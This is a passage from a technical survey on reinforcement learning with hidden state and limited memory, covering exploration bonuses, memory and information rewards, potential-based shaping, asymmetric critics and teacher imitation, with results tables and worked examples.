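Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus multiplies an agent's memory capacity when the task demands a lot of memory. But capacity is evidently not a single quantity. The GRU and the LSTM were by far the best at recalling ten symbols but gained least from the bonus on the hidden path, while RetNet failed completely at recall. Without a separate measure of the capacity that the hidden path requires, the explanation comes close to restating the result.

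Agents' memories differ in how well they replace old information. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a chain of corridors. Each corridor begins with a new instruction to turn left or right at its end, which cancels the previous instruction. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong turn loses 1, so the reward at every junction depends on memory, though the agent needs to remember only one bit. Older recurrent networks handled this best. Agents based on transformers, which store many past hidden states, often failed as soon as they had anything to overwrite, and several specially structured memories worked only under narrow conditions. An agent with ample storage may therefore fail to learn to remember, even when its reward depends directly on remembering.

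### Paying for progress, paying for nothing and charging for mistakes

The hidden-path reward is rare. To test whether this rarity was the problem, Malegaonkar and colleagues kept the task and the agents the same and added three other rewards, one at a time. The first gave 0.1 for each step of progress along the confirmed path. The second gave about 0.0008 for re-entering a known cell, which is irrelevant to the task. The third subtracted 1/128 (about 0.008) for each step off the path. The table again gives success rates without a bonus and with E3B.

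| Task reward | GRU | RetNet | GatedDeltaNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success only | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.16 → 0.56 | 0.17 → 0.63 |
| Plus payment for progress | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.67 → 0.65 |
| Plus payment for known cells | 0.03 → 0.18 | 0.07 → 0.55 | 0.02 → 0.62 |
| Minus charge for leaving the path | 0.00 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.55 | 0.00 → 0.58 |

Rewarding progress largely served the same purpose as an exploration bonus, and adding E3B made most agents worse. NovelD, which gives a bonus on fewer steps, did less harm and raised GatedDeltaNet from 0.67 to 0.82. Rewards for known cells were just as frequent but did not help exploration. Without a bonus, the agents learned to collect these rewards and rarely reached the goal, even though reaching it is worth far more than the 0.16 they could get at most by collecting forever. Malegaonkar and colleagues infer that what a reward is given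 for matters, not how often it is given. That is plausible, but each reward for progress is also 128 times as large as each reward for known cells. A fairer test would match the two rewards in size as well as frequency.

The penalty for leaving the path reduced every agent's success rate to zero, and the agents spent whole episodes on known safe cells. In the runs whose first success the researchers traced, agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they never received the reward that would have made the risk worthwhile. With either bonus, they first reached it within 10,000 steps. The bonus helped even when it was smaller than the penalty. NovelD's bonus per step was only about 0.3 times the penalty for a mistake, while E3B's was 2.6 times the penalty, but GatedDeltaNet recovered equally well with both.

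Malegaonkar and colleagues say that the penalty leaves the optimum unchanged because a perfect crossing incurs none, but this is true only for an agent that already knows the path. An agent that has to find the path must expect some mistakes, though the penalties for them are small compared with the reward. GatedDeltaNet with E3B made about seven mistakes per episode, for a total penalty of 0.05, and succeeded about 60% of the time. The agents that stayed put therefore had a large learning gap, which the penalty caused and a bonus mostly removed. On the cue task, a similar penalty on movement caused no such collapse.

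### Does the reward train the memory?

Reward machines offer an explanation of the three patterns. On the hidden path, a one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 at the goal reproduces the reward, so the reward doesn't directly depend on whether the agent remembers the path. In the recall task, any machine that reproduces the reward must store the whole sequence. The junction task from the start of this section lies between these. Any machine that reproduces its reward must record the cue, but the immediate rewards give the agent no reason to go and see it. In the simplified task, one of the four possible first moves leads to the side room. All four have an immediate reward of 0, so an agent that follows immediate rewards chooses at random and visits the side room a quarter of the time. It earns 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.54, even if it can read the machine's state. A potential that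 is higher when the agent knows the cue would raise this to 0.81.

Malegaonkar and colleagues also prove a theorem about when such help is unnecessary. If every machine that reproduces the reward is perfect, and no potential improves on following immediate rewards, then an agent that reads the machine's state and follows immediate rewards is already optimal. This fits a version of the recall task that rewards each correct symbol. They acknowledge that the theorem does not explain the difference between the other two tasks, and that the analysis applies to simplified versions of all three. The full cue task does not meet the first condition, because its corridor has cells that look alike. The experiments cover only discrete actions, one learning algorithm and bonuses of a similar kind, and they leave out transformers.

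Tests of the agents' memory suggest that the bonus changed where the agents went and what they did with their memory, but had little effect on what the memory held. The researchers had expected the bonus to teach the network to store more useful information. To check, they trained a simple classifier to read the relevant facts from the hidden state, with a score of 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect. On the hidden path, E3B raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate by more than 0.4 but its classifier score by only 0.016. The GRU and the LSTM saw their classifier scores fall slightly. On the cue task without a bonus, the classifier could read the cue from the GRU and the LSTM with scores of 0.93 and 0.88, although both agents chose at chance. An untrained network scored at least 0.94, so holding the cue seems to take no training. These tests used only two runs per combination, and the classifier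 could miss information stored in a complicated form.

### Rewards for keeping the right things

A reward can also apply to the memory itself. Demir (2021), in *Learning What to Memorize*, gave an agent a small store for past observations and let it decide at each step whether to add the current one. When the store is full, a new observation pushes out the oldest. The agent's intrinsic reward is

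β · [Σ (1 − P(o)) − c]

where the sum is over the stored observations, P(o) is how often observation o occurs, c is the number of slots and β sets the size of the reward. With one slot and β = 1, the agent receives −1 per step if the slot is empty, −0.8 if it holds a view that occurs 80% of the time, and −0.05 if it holds one that occurs 5% of the time. The idea is that rare observations, such as a particular corner, tell an agent more about where it is than another stretch of corridor.

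Demir tested the method on the cart task from Peshkin and colleagues, a maze with corridors that look alike, and a branching maze that gives directions only in the first two steps. The agent learned all three. On the branching maze, it came close to the best possible score, while two agents with LSTM networks learned nothing useful. Demir also varied β on that maze while keeping the memory the same. The agent learned slowly with β = 0 and clearly faster even with β = 0.2. It had the same policies available in both cases, so the reward must have reduced the learning gap.

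But a rare observation isn't necessarily useful. Random images on a noisy TV would all count as rare. And if a task required the agent to remember the common view in the example above, keeping it in memory would reduce the agent's reward by an extra 0.75 per step. At Demir's discount factor of 0.9, that adds up to 7.5 over a long episode, while a delivery in the cart task gives a reward of only 1.

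### Rewards for being certain

An agent that keeps a belief state can receive a reward directly for knowledge. An ordinary POMDP cannot reward knowledge this way, because its reward depends on the true state. Suppose an action is worth x in one state and y in the other. With an even belief, the agent expects (x + y)/2. If it first finds out which state it is in, it expects x half the time and y the other half, which gives the same average, so knowledge raises the expected reward only if it leads to better actions.

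A ρ-POMDP (rho-POMDP) removes this restriction and lets the reward be any function of the belief. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) gives the example of a reward for how far the belief is from uniform. With two states, this reward can be |b₁ − 1/2| + |b₂ − 1/2|, where b₁ and b₂ are the states' probabilities under the belief. It is 0 for a uniform belief, 0.8 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 1 when the agent is certain of either state.

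Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, measured the effect of such a reward on planners that track their beliefs exactly but look only a few steps ahead. They rewarded each test or observation by how much it was expected to reduce uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the belief, −Σ b ln b. The table compares planners with no information reward, with a weight of 1 on that reward, and with a larger weight. Points count only the objective reward, not the information reward.

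| Task | No information reward | Weight 1 | Larger weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnose one of four conditions | 89.2% right, −2.37 points | 97.1%, −1.50 | 99.3%, −3.63 (weight 100) |
| Find the best of four levers | 69.6% right, 5.65 points | 87.3%, 6.27 | 99.8%, 3.78 (weight 100) |
| Find a target on an 8-by-8 grid | 2.5% right | 66.5% | 98.0% (weight 100) |
| RockSample with eight rocks | 11.75 points | 19.57 | 20.82 (weight 5) |
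| Find faults in eight components | 73.0% right, −17.85 points | 87.9%, −20.60 | 94.9%, −22.82 (weight 5) |

The search for a target shows why a short-sighted planner needs the information reward. A right guess earns 10 points, a wrong guess loses 50, and each scan loses 1. A scan reports which half of the grid holds the target, with 80% accuracy. One scan raises the chance of a right guess from 1/64 to 1/40, which improves the expected result of guessing by only 0.56 points. Three scans improve it by 2.9 points but lose 3, so scanning is worthwhile only if the planner makes at least four scans. A planner that does not look that far ahead guesses immediately. With a weight of 1, the information reward adds about 0.19 points per scan, which is enough to make a plan of three scans worthwhile.

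Without discounting, these rewards also cancel in much the same way as potential-based shaping. Each one is the uncertainty before a test minus the expected uncertainty after it, so the total is the uncertainty at the start minus what remains when the agent commits to an answer. With four possible conditions, the uncertainty is at most ln 4, or 1.39. At a weight of 1, the agent can gain at most 1.39 points from information over the whole diagnosis task. At a weight of 100, it could gain up to 139 points, more than the 60-point difference between a right and a wrong diagnosis. The planner with that weight ran about 13 tests per case and lost more points on them than it gained from its extra accuracy.

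Cooper and Velasquez argue from theory that the weight on the information reward should be 1, so designers don't have to tune it. Their own results make this doubtful. A weight of 5 earned more points with the eight rocks, and with eight components the planner scored best with no information reward. In 100 random two-state tasks, a weight of 1 was close to the best choice in only 9% when the planner looked one step ahead and 32% when it looked three. The weight's effect also depends on the units of reward, because multiplying every objective reward by ten leaves the task unchanged but makes information worth a tenth as much by comparison.

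An information reward doesn't help when the objective reward already gives the planner enough reason to gather information. In the Tiger task, an agent listens to work out which of two doors hides a tiger before opening one. The penalty is 100 for opening the wrong door and only 1 for listening, so listening is worthwhile under the objective reward alone. Planners succeeded about 99.5% of the time with or without an information reward. The information reward could not replace the objective reward, however, and an agent that received only the information reward chose doors at chance level.

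### Memory rewards for language-model agents

Language models that read very long documents can face the same problem. Some read a document in chunks and keep only a short written memory, which they revise after each chunk, so they may discard a fact before they reach the passage that makes it important. In *Look Back to Reason Forward*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed both the memory and the reward to address this. Their agent, ReMemR1, saves all its earlier memories and can write queries to search them.

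During training, the agent receives a reward for a correct final answer and smaller rewards at each step. One step reward is for any increase in the share of the correct answer's words that the memory contains. Another is for a search that brings back words from the answer that were in neither the current memory nor the current chunk. The agent also receives a small reward for correct formatting. The training program computes these rewards from the correct answer, which the agent doesn't see.

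Shi and colleagues varied the weight on the final answer using a model with 3 billion parameters. The questions required facts from several documents hidden among up to 6,400. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column averages the results for 50, 200, 400, 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400 documents.

| Agent | 400 documents | 6,400 documents | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
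| Earlier agent that cannot search its past memories | 68.8 | 58.8 | 63.1 |
| With search, final answer only | 59.6 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| With search, 80% weight on the final answer | 74.0 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| With search, 50% weight on the final answer | 66.1 | 65.4 | 63.9 |
| With search, 20% weight on the final answer | 62.5 | 52.0 | 55.8 |

On average, search added only half a point when the agent was rewarded for the final answer alone, and modest step rewards added another four points. Much of this difference comes from the test with 400 documents, where the agent trained only on final answers did unusually badly. Without that test, search adds about 2.4 points and step rewards about 1.9. Too much weight on the step rewards hurt performance. When the final answer received only 20% of the weight, the agent did worse than the earlier agent that could not search.

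Access to old memories was not enough by itself. When Shi and colleagues had the earlier agent follow a fixed rule of searching its memories for the question's words at every step, its score rose from 58.8 to 60.9 with 6,400 documents but fell from 68.8 to 60.9 with 400. An agent has to learn what to search for, and the step rewards appear to help it do so. None of the agents compared had step rewards without search, so the results do not show how much the same rewards would have improved the simpler memory.

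## Whether the agent lacks a good policy or fails to learn it

Potential-based shaping cannot raise the best return a limited agent can achieve, but many such agents perform far below that level. Whether shaping can help them improve depends on what the designer computes the potential from. A potential based on the agent's own observations cannot change which actions standard value-learning methods end up preferring, at least when the agent explores in a fixed way, but one based on the hidden state can improve or worsen those preferences.

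### What value learning settles on

TD(0), the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, estimates the return of a fixed policy from each situation. After every step it moves its estimate for the current observation o a little towards r + γV(o′), where r is the reward it has just received and V(o′) is its estimate for the next observation. Singh and colleagues proved that under aliasing the estimates settle at the solution of

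V(o) = Σₛ P(s | o) · [R(s) + γ Σ P(o′ | s) · V(o′)]

Here P(s | o) is the long-run fraction of the time that the hidden state is s when the agent observes o, R(s) is the average immediate reward in s, and the inner sum is over next observations. The true value of o is the average of W(s) over the same hidden states, where W(s) is the policy's expected return from s. TD(0)'s value differs from this because TD(0) distinguishes hidden states for only one step, then uses V(o′), which averages over every way of reaching o′.

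Q-learning has the same weakness. If the agent explores with fixed probabilities and keeps trying every action, its table settles at

Q(o, a) = Σₛ P(s | o, a) · [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(o′ | s, a) · max Q(o′, ·)]

As in the two-state task, the result depends on how the agent explores.

Singh and colleagues give a small example of the error, retold here with rooms. An agent starts equally often in a red room or a blue room, which it can tell apart. Each room leads to its own hall, but the two halls look the same. The agent gets a reward of 2 for leaving the hall after the red room and 0 for leaving the hall after the blue room. Without discounting, the red room is therefore worth 2 and the blue room 0. TD(0) treats the two halls as one and assigns it a value of 1, the average of the two rewards. Since moving from either room to the hall gives no immediate reward, TD(0) also assigns both rooms a value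 of 1.

If the agent can choose its room, the best policy is to pick the red one. This requires no memory, so the agent has no representation gap. But if it picks red with probability p, it values both rooms at 2p. Because the two values are equal for every p, more training will never make them differ.

### A potential based on observations

Suppose the designer gives each observation o a potential φ(o), so that every step earns an extra γφ(o′) − φ(o). If V solves the TD(0) equation without shaping, then V(o) − φ(o) solves it with shaping. To check this, put V(o) − φ(o) into the right-hand side:

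Σₛ P(s | o) · [R(s) + Σ P(o′ | s) · (γφ(o′) − φ(o) + γV(o′) − γφ(o′))]

The two γφ(o′) terms cancel. The term −φ(o) is the same for every hidden state that can produce o, so it comes out of the average and leaves V(o) − φ(o). When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so TD(0) converges to V(o) − φ(o).

The same steps work for Q-learning, because φ(o′) is the same for every action at o′ and comes out of the maximum:

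Q′(o, a) = Q(o, a) − φ(o)

All the actions at an observation lose the same amount of value, so the agent's preferred action stays the same. In the rooms example, a potential of c on the hall changes only the hall's value, which falls by c. The agent earns an extra c for entering the hall from a room, which offsets that drop, so the rooms keep their old values and the tie remains.

Such a potential can still affect how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora proved that shaping is equivalent to starting with a different table. The proof compares one update at a time and doesn't require the table's rows to be true states, so it also applies to a potential based on observations. If the table guides exploration, changing its starting values can also change which hidden states the agent visits, and so the preferences it ends up with. With fixed exploration, the agent ends up with the same preferences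 as it would without the potential.

### A potential based on hidden states

The cancellation fails if two states that produce the same observation have different potentials. Suppose the hall after the red room has a potential of 2 and everything else has a potential of 0. Entering that hall now earns an extra 2, and leaving it earns 0, the usual 2 minus the potential of 2. Leaving the other hall also earns 0, so TD(0) assigns their shared observation a value of 0. It values the red room at 2 and the blue room at 0, which are their true values.

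| | True value | TD(0), no shaping | TD(0), potential of 2 on the red room's hall | TD(0), potential of 2 on the blue room's hall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red room | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue room | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

This does not contradict the shaping theorem, because every policy's total return is the same with and without the extra rewards. The agent now receives its 2 while it can still see which room it is leaving, instead of one step later, when it can no longer tell. An agent that chooses its own room now learns to pick red and earns 2, so the potential has closed a learning gap.

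In the last column, the potential is on the wrong hall, and the agent learns the worst policy even though the potential preserves the ranking of policies. The agent values the blue room 2 higher than the red one, however often it visits each. In an MDP, experience would eventually correct a bad potential. Here the correction comes in the hall, where the agent cannot connect it to either room, so the error is permanent.

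An ideal potential Φ(s) would equal W(s), the true return of the current policy from each hidden state. The shaped reward would then average zero in every state, so TD(0) would have no differing state values to blend. The value of an action at an observation would be its advantage averaged across the hidden states, meaning how much more the agent would earn by taking that action once and then returning to its policy. A memoryless agent needs to know exactly this to improve its action at one observation. However, an agent that always takes the highest-valued action still could not learn to choose by coin-flip, as the two-state task requires.

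The designer could also leave the reward alone and change the learning method. TD(λ) mixes estimates that look one step ahead with estimates that look further, and λ sets the weight on the longer ones. In the rooms example it values the rooms at 1 + λ and 1 − λ, so the red room gets the higher value whenever λ is above 0. At λ = 1 the method averages the returns of complete episodes, and the values are exact. Raising λ usually makes the estimates noisier, but for this kind of error it is an alternative to hidden-state shaping that changes only one setting of the learner.

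### Crossing lava with a limited view

Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran the most direct test of shaping for memoryless agents. They trained 160 agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities in small steps with the help of a critic. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening lies between the start and the goal. LavaCrossing replaces the wall with a line of lava that ends the episode with no reward if the agent steps into it. Reaching the goal earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed. Both the policy and the critic saw only a seven-by-seven or five-by-five patch of cells.

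They compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and one on the shortest path around obstacles. Both start at −1 and rise to 0 at the goal. Both use information that the agent lacks, but only the second accounts for the wall or the lava. Each agent trained for three million steps and was tested regularly on unseen maps under the task's own reward. The table gives the average success rate over these tests and, in brackets, how many of the ten runs never learned the task.

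| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LavaCrossing, 7 by 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| LavaCrossing, 5 by 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 by 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 by 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential improved on no shaping with both views, clearly with the smaller one (p = 0.007) and borderline with the larger (p = 0.0499). Shaped agents also ended up succeeding more often, 93% of the time versus 76% for unshaped agents with the larger view, and 89% versus 71% with the smaller. The unshaped agents had the same network and view, so the same policies were available to them, and the difference is entirely a learning gap.

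The unshaped agents' failures suggest that the gain came from guiding agents to the opening in the lava. By the end of training with the larger view, unshaped agents died in fewer than 2% of episodes but ran out of time in 22%, and in 88% of those timeouts they never crossed the lava line. They had learned to avoid lava but often could not find the opening. The shortest path leads through the opening, while the straight line often points across the lava. With the larger view, agents timed out before crossing in 23% of episodes under the straight-line potential, compared with 6% under the shortest-path one.

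So the potential probably helped mainly by guiding exploration rather than by correcting the kind of error in the rooms example. PPO's critic learned from multi-step estimates with λ = 0.95, which would give the two rooms values of 1.95 and 0.05 even without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not try giving the shortest-path distance directly to the critic, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

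The form of the reward mattered as well as the information in it. In another 20 runs, the agents received a reward for each reduction in straight-line distance and no penalty for moving away. None of them learned either task. They learned to step back and forth between two cells, which was worth about 2 if continued forever, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

### Early deaths and runs that never learned

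Shaping also caused more episodes to end in lava early in training. During the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 23% of LavaCrossing episodes ended this way without shaping, 29% with the shortest-path potential and 53% with the straight-line one. With the smaller view, the figures were 19%, 43% and 58%.

This happens because the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, in lava as well as at the goal. Halfway along the route the straight-line potential is about −0.5, so stepping into lava brings an immediate shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal brings about 0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping rewards have the same discounted total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best policy. But an untrained agent responds to immediate rewards long before it can estimate the total reward of a whole episode.

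Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential by 0.118 next to lava to warn the agent, but this made no detectable difference. By the same rule, the lower potential adds 0.118 to the reward for stepping from such a cell into the lava, which works against the warning.

On SimpleCrossing, agents already did well without shaping, so shaping had little room to help. With the smaller view, it sometimes hurt. The straight-line potential lowered the average success rate by 0.12, a statistically significant drop. With the shortest-path potential, three of the ten runs never learned the task, and in almost every episode their agents went in loops until time ran out. The other seven runs did very well, so the average difference was not significant.

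One possible cause of the failures was the small term (γ − 1)Φ(s′) in each shaping reward. When the potential is negative, this term is positive, so the agent earns a little at every step for being far from the goal. Discounting makes this harmless over a whole episode, but PPO learns from shorter stretches and rescales the rewards. In the failed runs, the agent collected a total of 2.5 to 2.8 points before discounting in an episode that timed out, compared with about 2.1 in one that reached the goal.

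To test this, Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential by 1 everywhere except where episodes end, so that standing still brought a small penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, whereas none failed without shaping. The remainder therefore does not fully explain the failures. The cause is still unknown, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the critic may be unable to learn the shaped values from such a small view.

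They had also predicted that shaping would help more with the smaller view, because the agent is missing more there. They measured the benefit by counting the steps an agent took to reach the goal after crossing the line. None of the four comparisons between the two views showed a clear difference. This is weak evidence that view size does not matter, because the remaining route was only 6 to 14 steps long and the estimates were imprecise. For the straight-line potential on LavaCrossing, the interval ran from 18 fewer steps to 7 more.

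### Giving the information to the critic instead

A critic that sees only the observation estimates V(o) and learns from its prediction errors. With hidden-state shaping, the error can be rearranged as

r + γ[V(o′) + Φ(s′)] − [V(o) + Φ(s)]

This is the error that a critic of the form V(o) + Φ(s) would make without shaping. Shaping therefore acts like a fixed term in the critic's estimate that the designer chooses and that depends on the hidden state. As Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, a critic that can learn to subtract Φ(s) makes the same errors with or without shaping, apart from complications such as rescaled rewards. The potential matters most when it depends on something the critic cannot observe.

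The next step is to let the critic learn for itself how to use the hidden state. A simulator can provide the full state during training, and the critic is no longer needed afterwards, so the finished policy can still rely on observations alone. Researchers call this method an asymmetric actor-critic, where the actor is the policy. *Partial Observability and Asymmetric Observability* (Lambrechts, 2025) lists successes in controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor, champion-level drone racing and the driving game Gran Turismo.

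*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) explains why this can help. Its example has two labelled doors. One leads to a treasure room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other leads to a tiger's room that gives none. Both rooms are dark, so they look the same from inside. The agent can enter the room or switch doors, and it needs only the label in front of it to act optimally.

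If the agent always enters, with γ = 0.9 and equally frequent starts in all four places, standing at the treasure door is worth 9 and standing at the tiger's door is worth 0. TD(0) values a dark room at 5 and therefore both doors at 4.5. At the tiger's door, switching first then appears to be worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, so the agent prefers to walk in. A critic given the state gets all of these values right. A potential of 10 on the treasure room and 0 elsewhere would also correct the choice, because entering the treasure room would earn 0.9 × 10 = 9 at once and each later step there would earn 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. But to set that potential, the designer would have to know the treasure room's value, which the critic learns.

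Lambrechts and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error of a critic that sees the state and of one that does not. Both bounds include a term that shrinks with training and two terms for other approximations. The bound for the critic without the state has a further term, which measures how far the belief implied by the agent's memory is from the true belief. Looking several steps ahead reduces this term, in line with the benefit of λ in the rooms example, but more training does not. Giving the critic the state also improves the bound on the policy's shortfall, although the error in estimating how to change the policy may grow. The analysis assumes linear approximations and a fixed memory rule, so it identifies a source of improvement but does not predict its size.

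### When seeing the state misleads the critic

A critic given only the state can be worse than one given none of it. In the junction task of Malegaonkar and colleagues, a side room shows which of two objects is right, so looking there helps only an agent that remembers what it saw. For an agent that does remember, being at the junction is worth 1 if it has looked and 0.5 if it has not. The physical state is the same in both cases, so if the agent looks half the time, a state-only critic assigns both a value of 0.75. Going straight to the junction then appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and looking first appears to be worth 0.81 × 0.75 = 0.608. The agent therefore learns to skip the side room, although looking first would earn 0.81 and going straight earns 0.45.

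Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove that this bias is general. The return depends on both the state, which determines what the environment will do, and the agent's history, which determines what the agent will do. The bias also affects memoryless agents when one state can produce several observations, because a state-only critic averages over the observations the agent might have received instead of using the one it did receive.

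Their remedy is a critic that sees both the history and the state. Its values for any given history average to that history's correct value, so it introduces no bias. They compared three critics on eight navigation tasks that require searching and remembering, with 20 runs for each setting. The state-only critic was competitive on one task, but on the others it failed, settled on a poor policy, or learned and then collapsed. The combined critic matched or beat the alternatives on every task, and on two it was the only one that produced a working policy. In those two tasks, the agent has to visit a priest to find out which branch of a fork leads to heaven and which to hell.

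The history already determines the correct value, but Baisero and Amato suggest that the state still helps by serving as a summary, which saves the critic from having to work out what matters in a long history. If so, the state only makes learning faster and more reliable. The critic may not need the full state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) shows that policy updates stay unbiased when the critic uses any signal that depends on the state, such as an extra sensor in the laboratory, and proposes two ways to measure which signals are worth using.

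Extra information does not make every problem easy, however. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the standard method with the combined critic can need more than polynomially many samples, even when observations are reasonably informative. The proof relies on common assumptions about computational hardness. The paper's own version needs only polynomially many samples because it also learns an approximate belief and updates the policy for all short histories at once.

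### Teachers that the agent cannot copy

Another way to use hidden information is to train a teacher that sees the state and have the agent imitate it. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) uses a choice between two doors to show how this can fail. Opening the correct door gives a reward of 1 and opening the wrong one gives 0. Listening first reveals the correct door but subtracts 0.1. The teacher already knows which door is correct, so it never listens. An agent that copies it learns to open a door at random and gets an average reward of 0.5, when listening first would give 0.9.

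Imitation can fail even when the student has no way to gather information. In a second version, listening is impossible, and the left door gives a reward of 2 when it is correct, while the right door still gives 1. The teacher opens each door half the time. The student copies those frequencies without learning how much each choice is worth, so it earns 0.75 on average. Always opening the left door would earn an average of 1.

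Using the same teacher to supply a potential avoids this mistake. If the potential of each hidden state is what the teacher would earn there, 2 or 1, then the shaping reward is −2 or −1 respectively, whichever door the student opens, because the episode ends after one choice. The left door averages 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the right door 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the student still prefers the left. Shaping adds the teacher's knowledge to the task's reward instead of replacing that reward, as imitation does. Li and colleagues object that shaping with a teacher's values is indirect and may require additional learning.

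Cai and colleagues construct one-step tasks in which the copied policy remains worse than the best available one even with unlimited data. The gap in reward grows as the observations become less informative, up to nearly a quarter of the maximum reward. They also show that copying works efficiently when the first observation reveals the first state and each later state is determined by the previous state, the last action and the new observation together. A student can then work out the state step by step and act as the teacher would, but it needs memory to do so.

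A memoryless student can still do well by luck. In the two-state task, a teacher that sees the state alternates between the two actions, so its student learns to choose each action half the time. This is the best memoryless policy, which Q-learning could not find, and the student learns it only because the task is symmetric.

Li and colleagues' solution is to keep the teacher's policy close to one the student can copy. The two train together. In each round, the teacher improves its policy using the hidden state, the student copies the result as well as it can, and the teacher then restarts from the student's policy. In the second door task, the teacher gains more from opening the left door when it is correct than from opening the right door when that is correct. Suppose the teacher's probability of going left rises by 0.2 when the left door is correct and falls by 0.1 when the right door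 is. The student can't see which door is correct, so it copies the average change, and its probability of going left rises by 0.05. Over many rounds, the student learns to always go left. Li and colleagues prove that, in the idealised version of the method, each round amounts to an ordinary reinforcement-learning update within the student's policy class. The practical versions did considerably better than existing methods on simulated robots with noisy sensors and on tasks that require memory.

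### Rewards at landmarks

Hidden-state potentials require a simulator or a map. *Landmark Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning with Hidden States* (Demir, Çilden and Polat, 2019) needs neither because it uses landmarks, which are observations, or estimates based on recent observations, that can come from only one state. The agent gets no shaping reward between landmarks. When it travels from landmark l to landmark l′, it receives γV(l′) − V(l), where V is an estimate that the method learns from earlier trips between landmarks.

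They tested this on a grid of six rooms with landmarks near the doorways. The agent sensed only roughly how far it was from the wall in each direction, so the rooms looked much alike. They added the shaping rewards to a learning method already designed for tasks with landmarks. Over 100 runs, the agent learned faster and found a better policy. The shaping gave the agent no new observations or memory to act on, so the better policy must already have been available to it without shaping.

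This does more than an observation potential could, because the reward depends on which landmark the agent visited last. An agent in an ambiguous corridor therefore receives different rewards on arrival depending on where it came from. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the agent receives a bonus when it arrives at a landmark and loses it only on reaching the next one. If that takes several steps and γ is below 1, discounting makes the loss smaller than the bonus, so the two no longer cancel exactly. At γ = 0.9, the value used in the experiment, more than half of the bonus remains if the landmarks are ten steps apart. The designer also has to know in advance which observations are landmarks.

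### Potentials over beliefs

An agent that keeps a belief state can receive shaping rewards for changes in that belief, without anyone needing to see the true state. Eck and colleagues describe three kinds of potential. The first averages ordinary state potentials over the belief, the second measures how certain the agent is, and the third ranks some beliefs above others, such as knowing about the rocks before leaving.

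The choice of potential matters, as the door task with listening shows. A planner that looks only one step ahead and starts with an even belief opens a door at once, because opening is worth 0.5 and listening costs 0.1. The teacher earns 1 whichever door is correct, so averaging its values over the belief gives a potential of 1 until the episode ends and 0 afterwards. Without discounting, opening a door is then worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and listening is worth −0.1 + 1 − 1 = −0.1, so the planner listens. But it would listen even if listening revealed nothing, and in that case it would never open a door. If the potential is instead the probability of the more likely door, it rises from 0.5 to 1 when the planner hears the answer and is 0 once the episode ends. Listening is then worth −0.1 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 and opening a door immediately is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the planner listens, opens the correct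 door and earns 0.9. If listening revealed nothing, it would be worth −0.1, and the planner would open a door at once.

In RockSample, the rock-inspection task, Eck and colleagues compared three potentials over a range of planning depths. At the shortest depths, all three led to a higher objective return than planning without shaping, and none was significantly worse at any depth. The potential that discouraged leaving early did best by far.

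*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) applies the averaging kind to reward machines whose event detectors make mistakes. The agent cannot be sure which state the machine is in, so it keeps a probability for each state and uses the expected potential. In an example with γ = 0.9, the finished state has a potential of 1 and the others have 0. If a new reading raises the probability of being finished from 0.2 to 0.7, the agent receives 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.43. If a later reading lowers the probability back to 0.2, the agent receives 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.52, so it gains nothing by collecting false alarms.

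## Whether a reward that depends on history is a form of memory

The best evidence that a new reward can help an agent with aliased observations comes from the corridor world, where a bird looks for worms. In the version described earlier, the bird always knew where the worm was, but Sorg and colleagues also ran a version in which it sees the worm only when standing on it. With a new reward, the bird went from getting almost no worms to getting about two-thirds as many as an agent that tracks its beliefs. This seems to contradict the claim that no reward can overcome the limit set by an agent's observations, but whether it does depends on what the new reward gave the bird.

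### A worm the bird cannot see

As before, the three corridors are joined at the left, and each new worm appears at a different right-hand end from the last. The bird sees its own location, whether it has just eaten and whether its cell contains a worm. It plans with no limit on depth, using a model that is again built by counting and that treats observations as if they were states.

| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
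| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective reward | 0.0000086 | 116,000 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Best internal reward found | 0.0745 | 13.4 |
| Belief state | 0.1153 | 8.7 |

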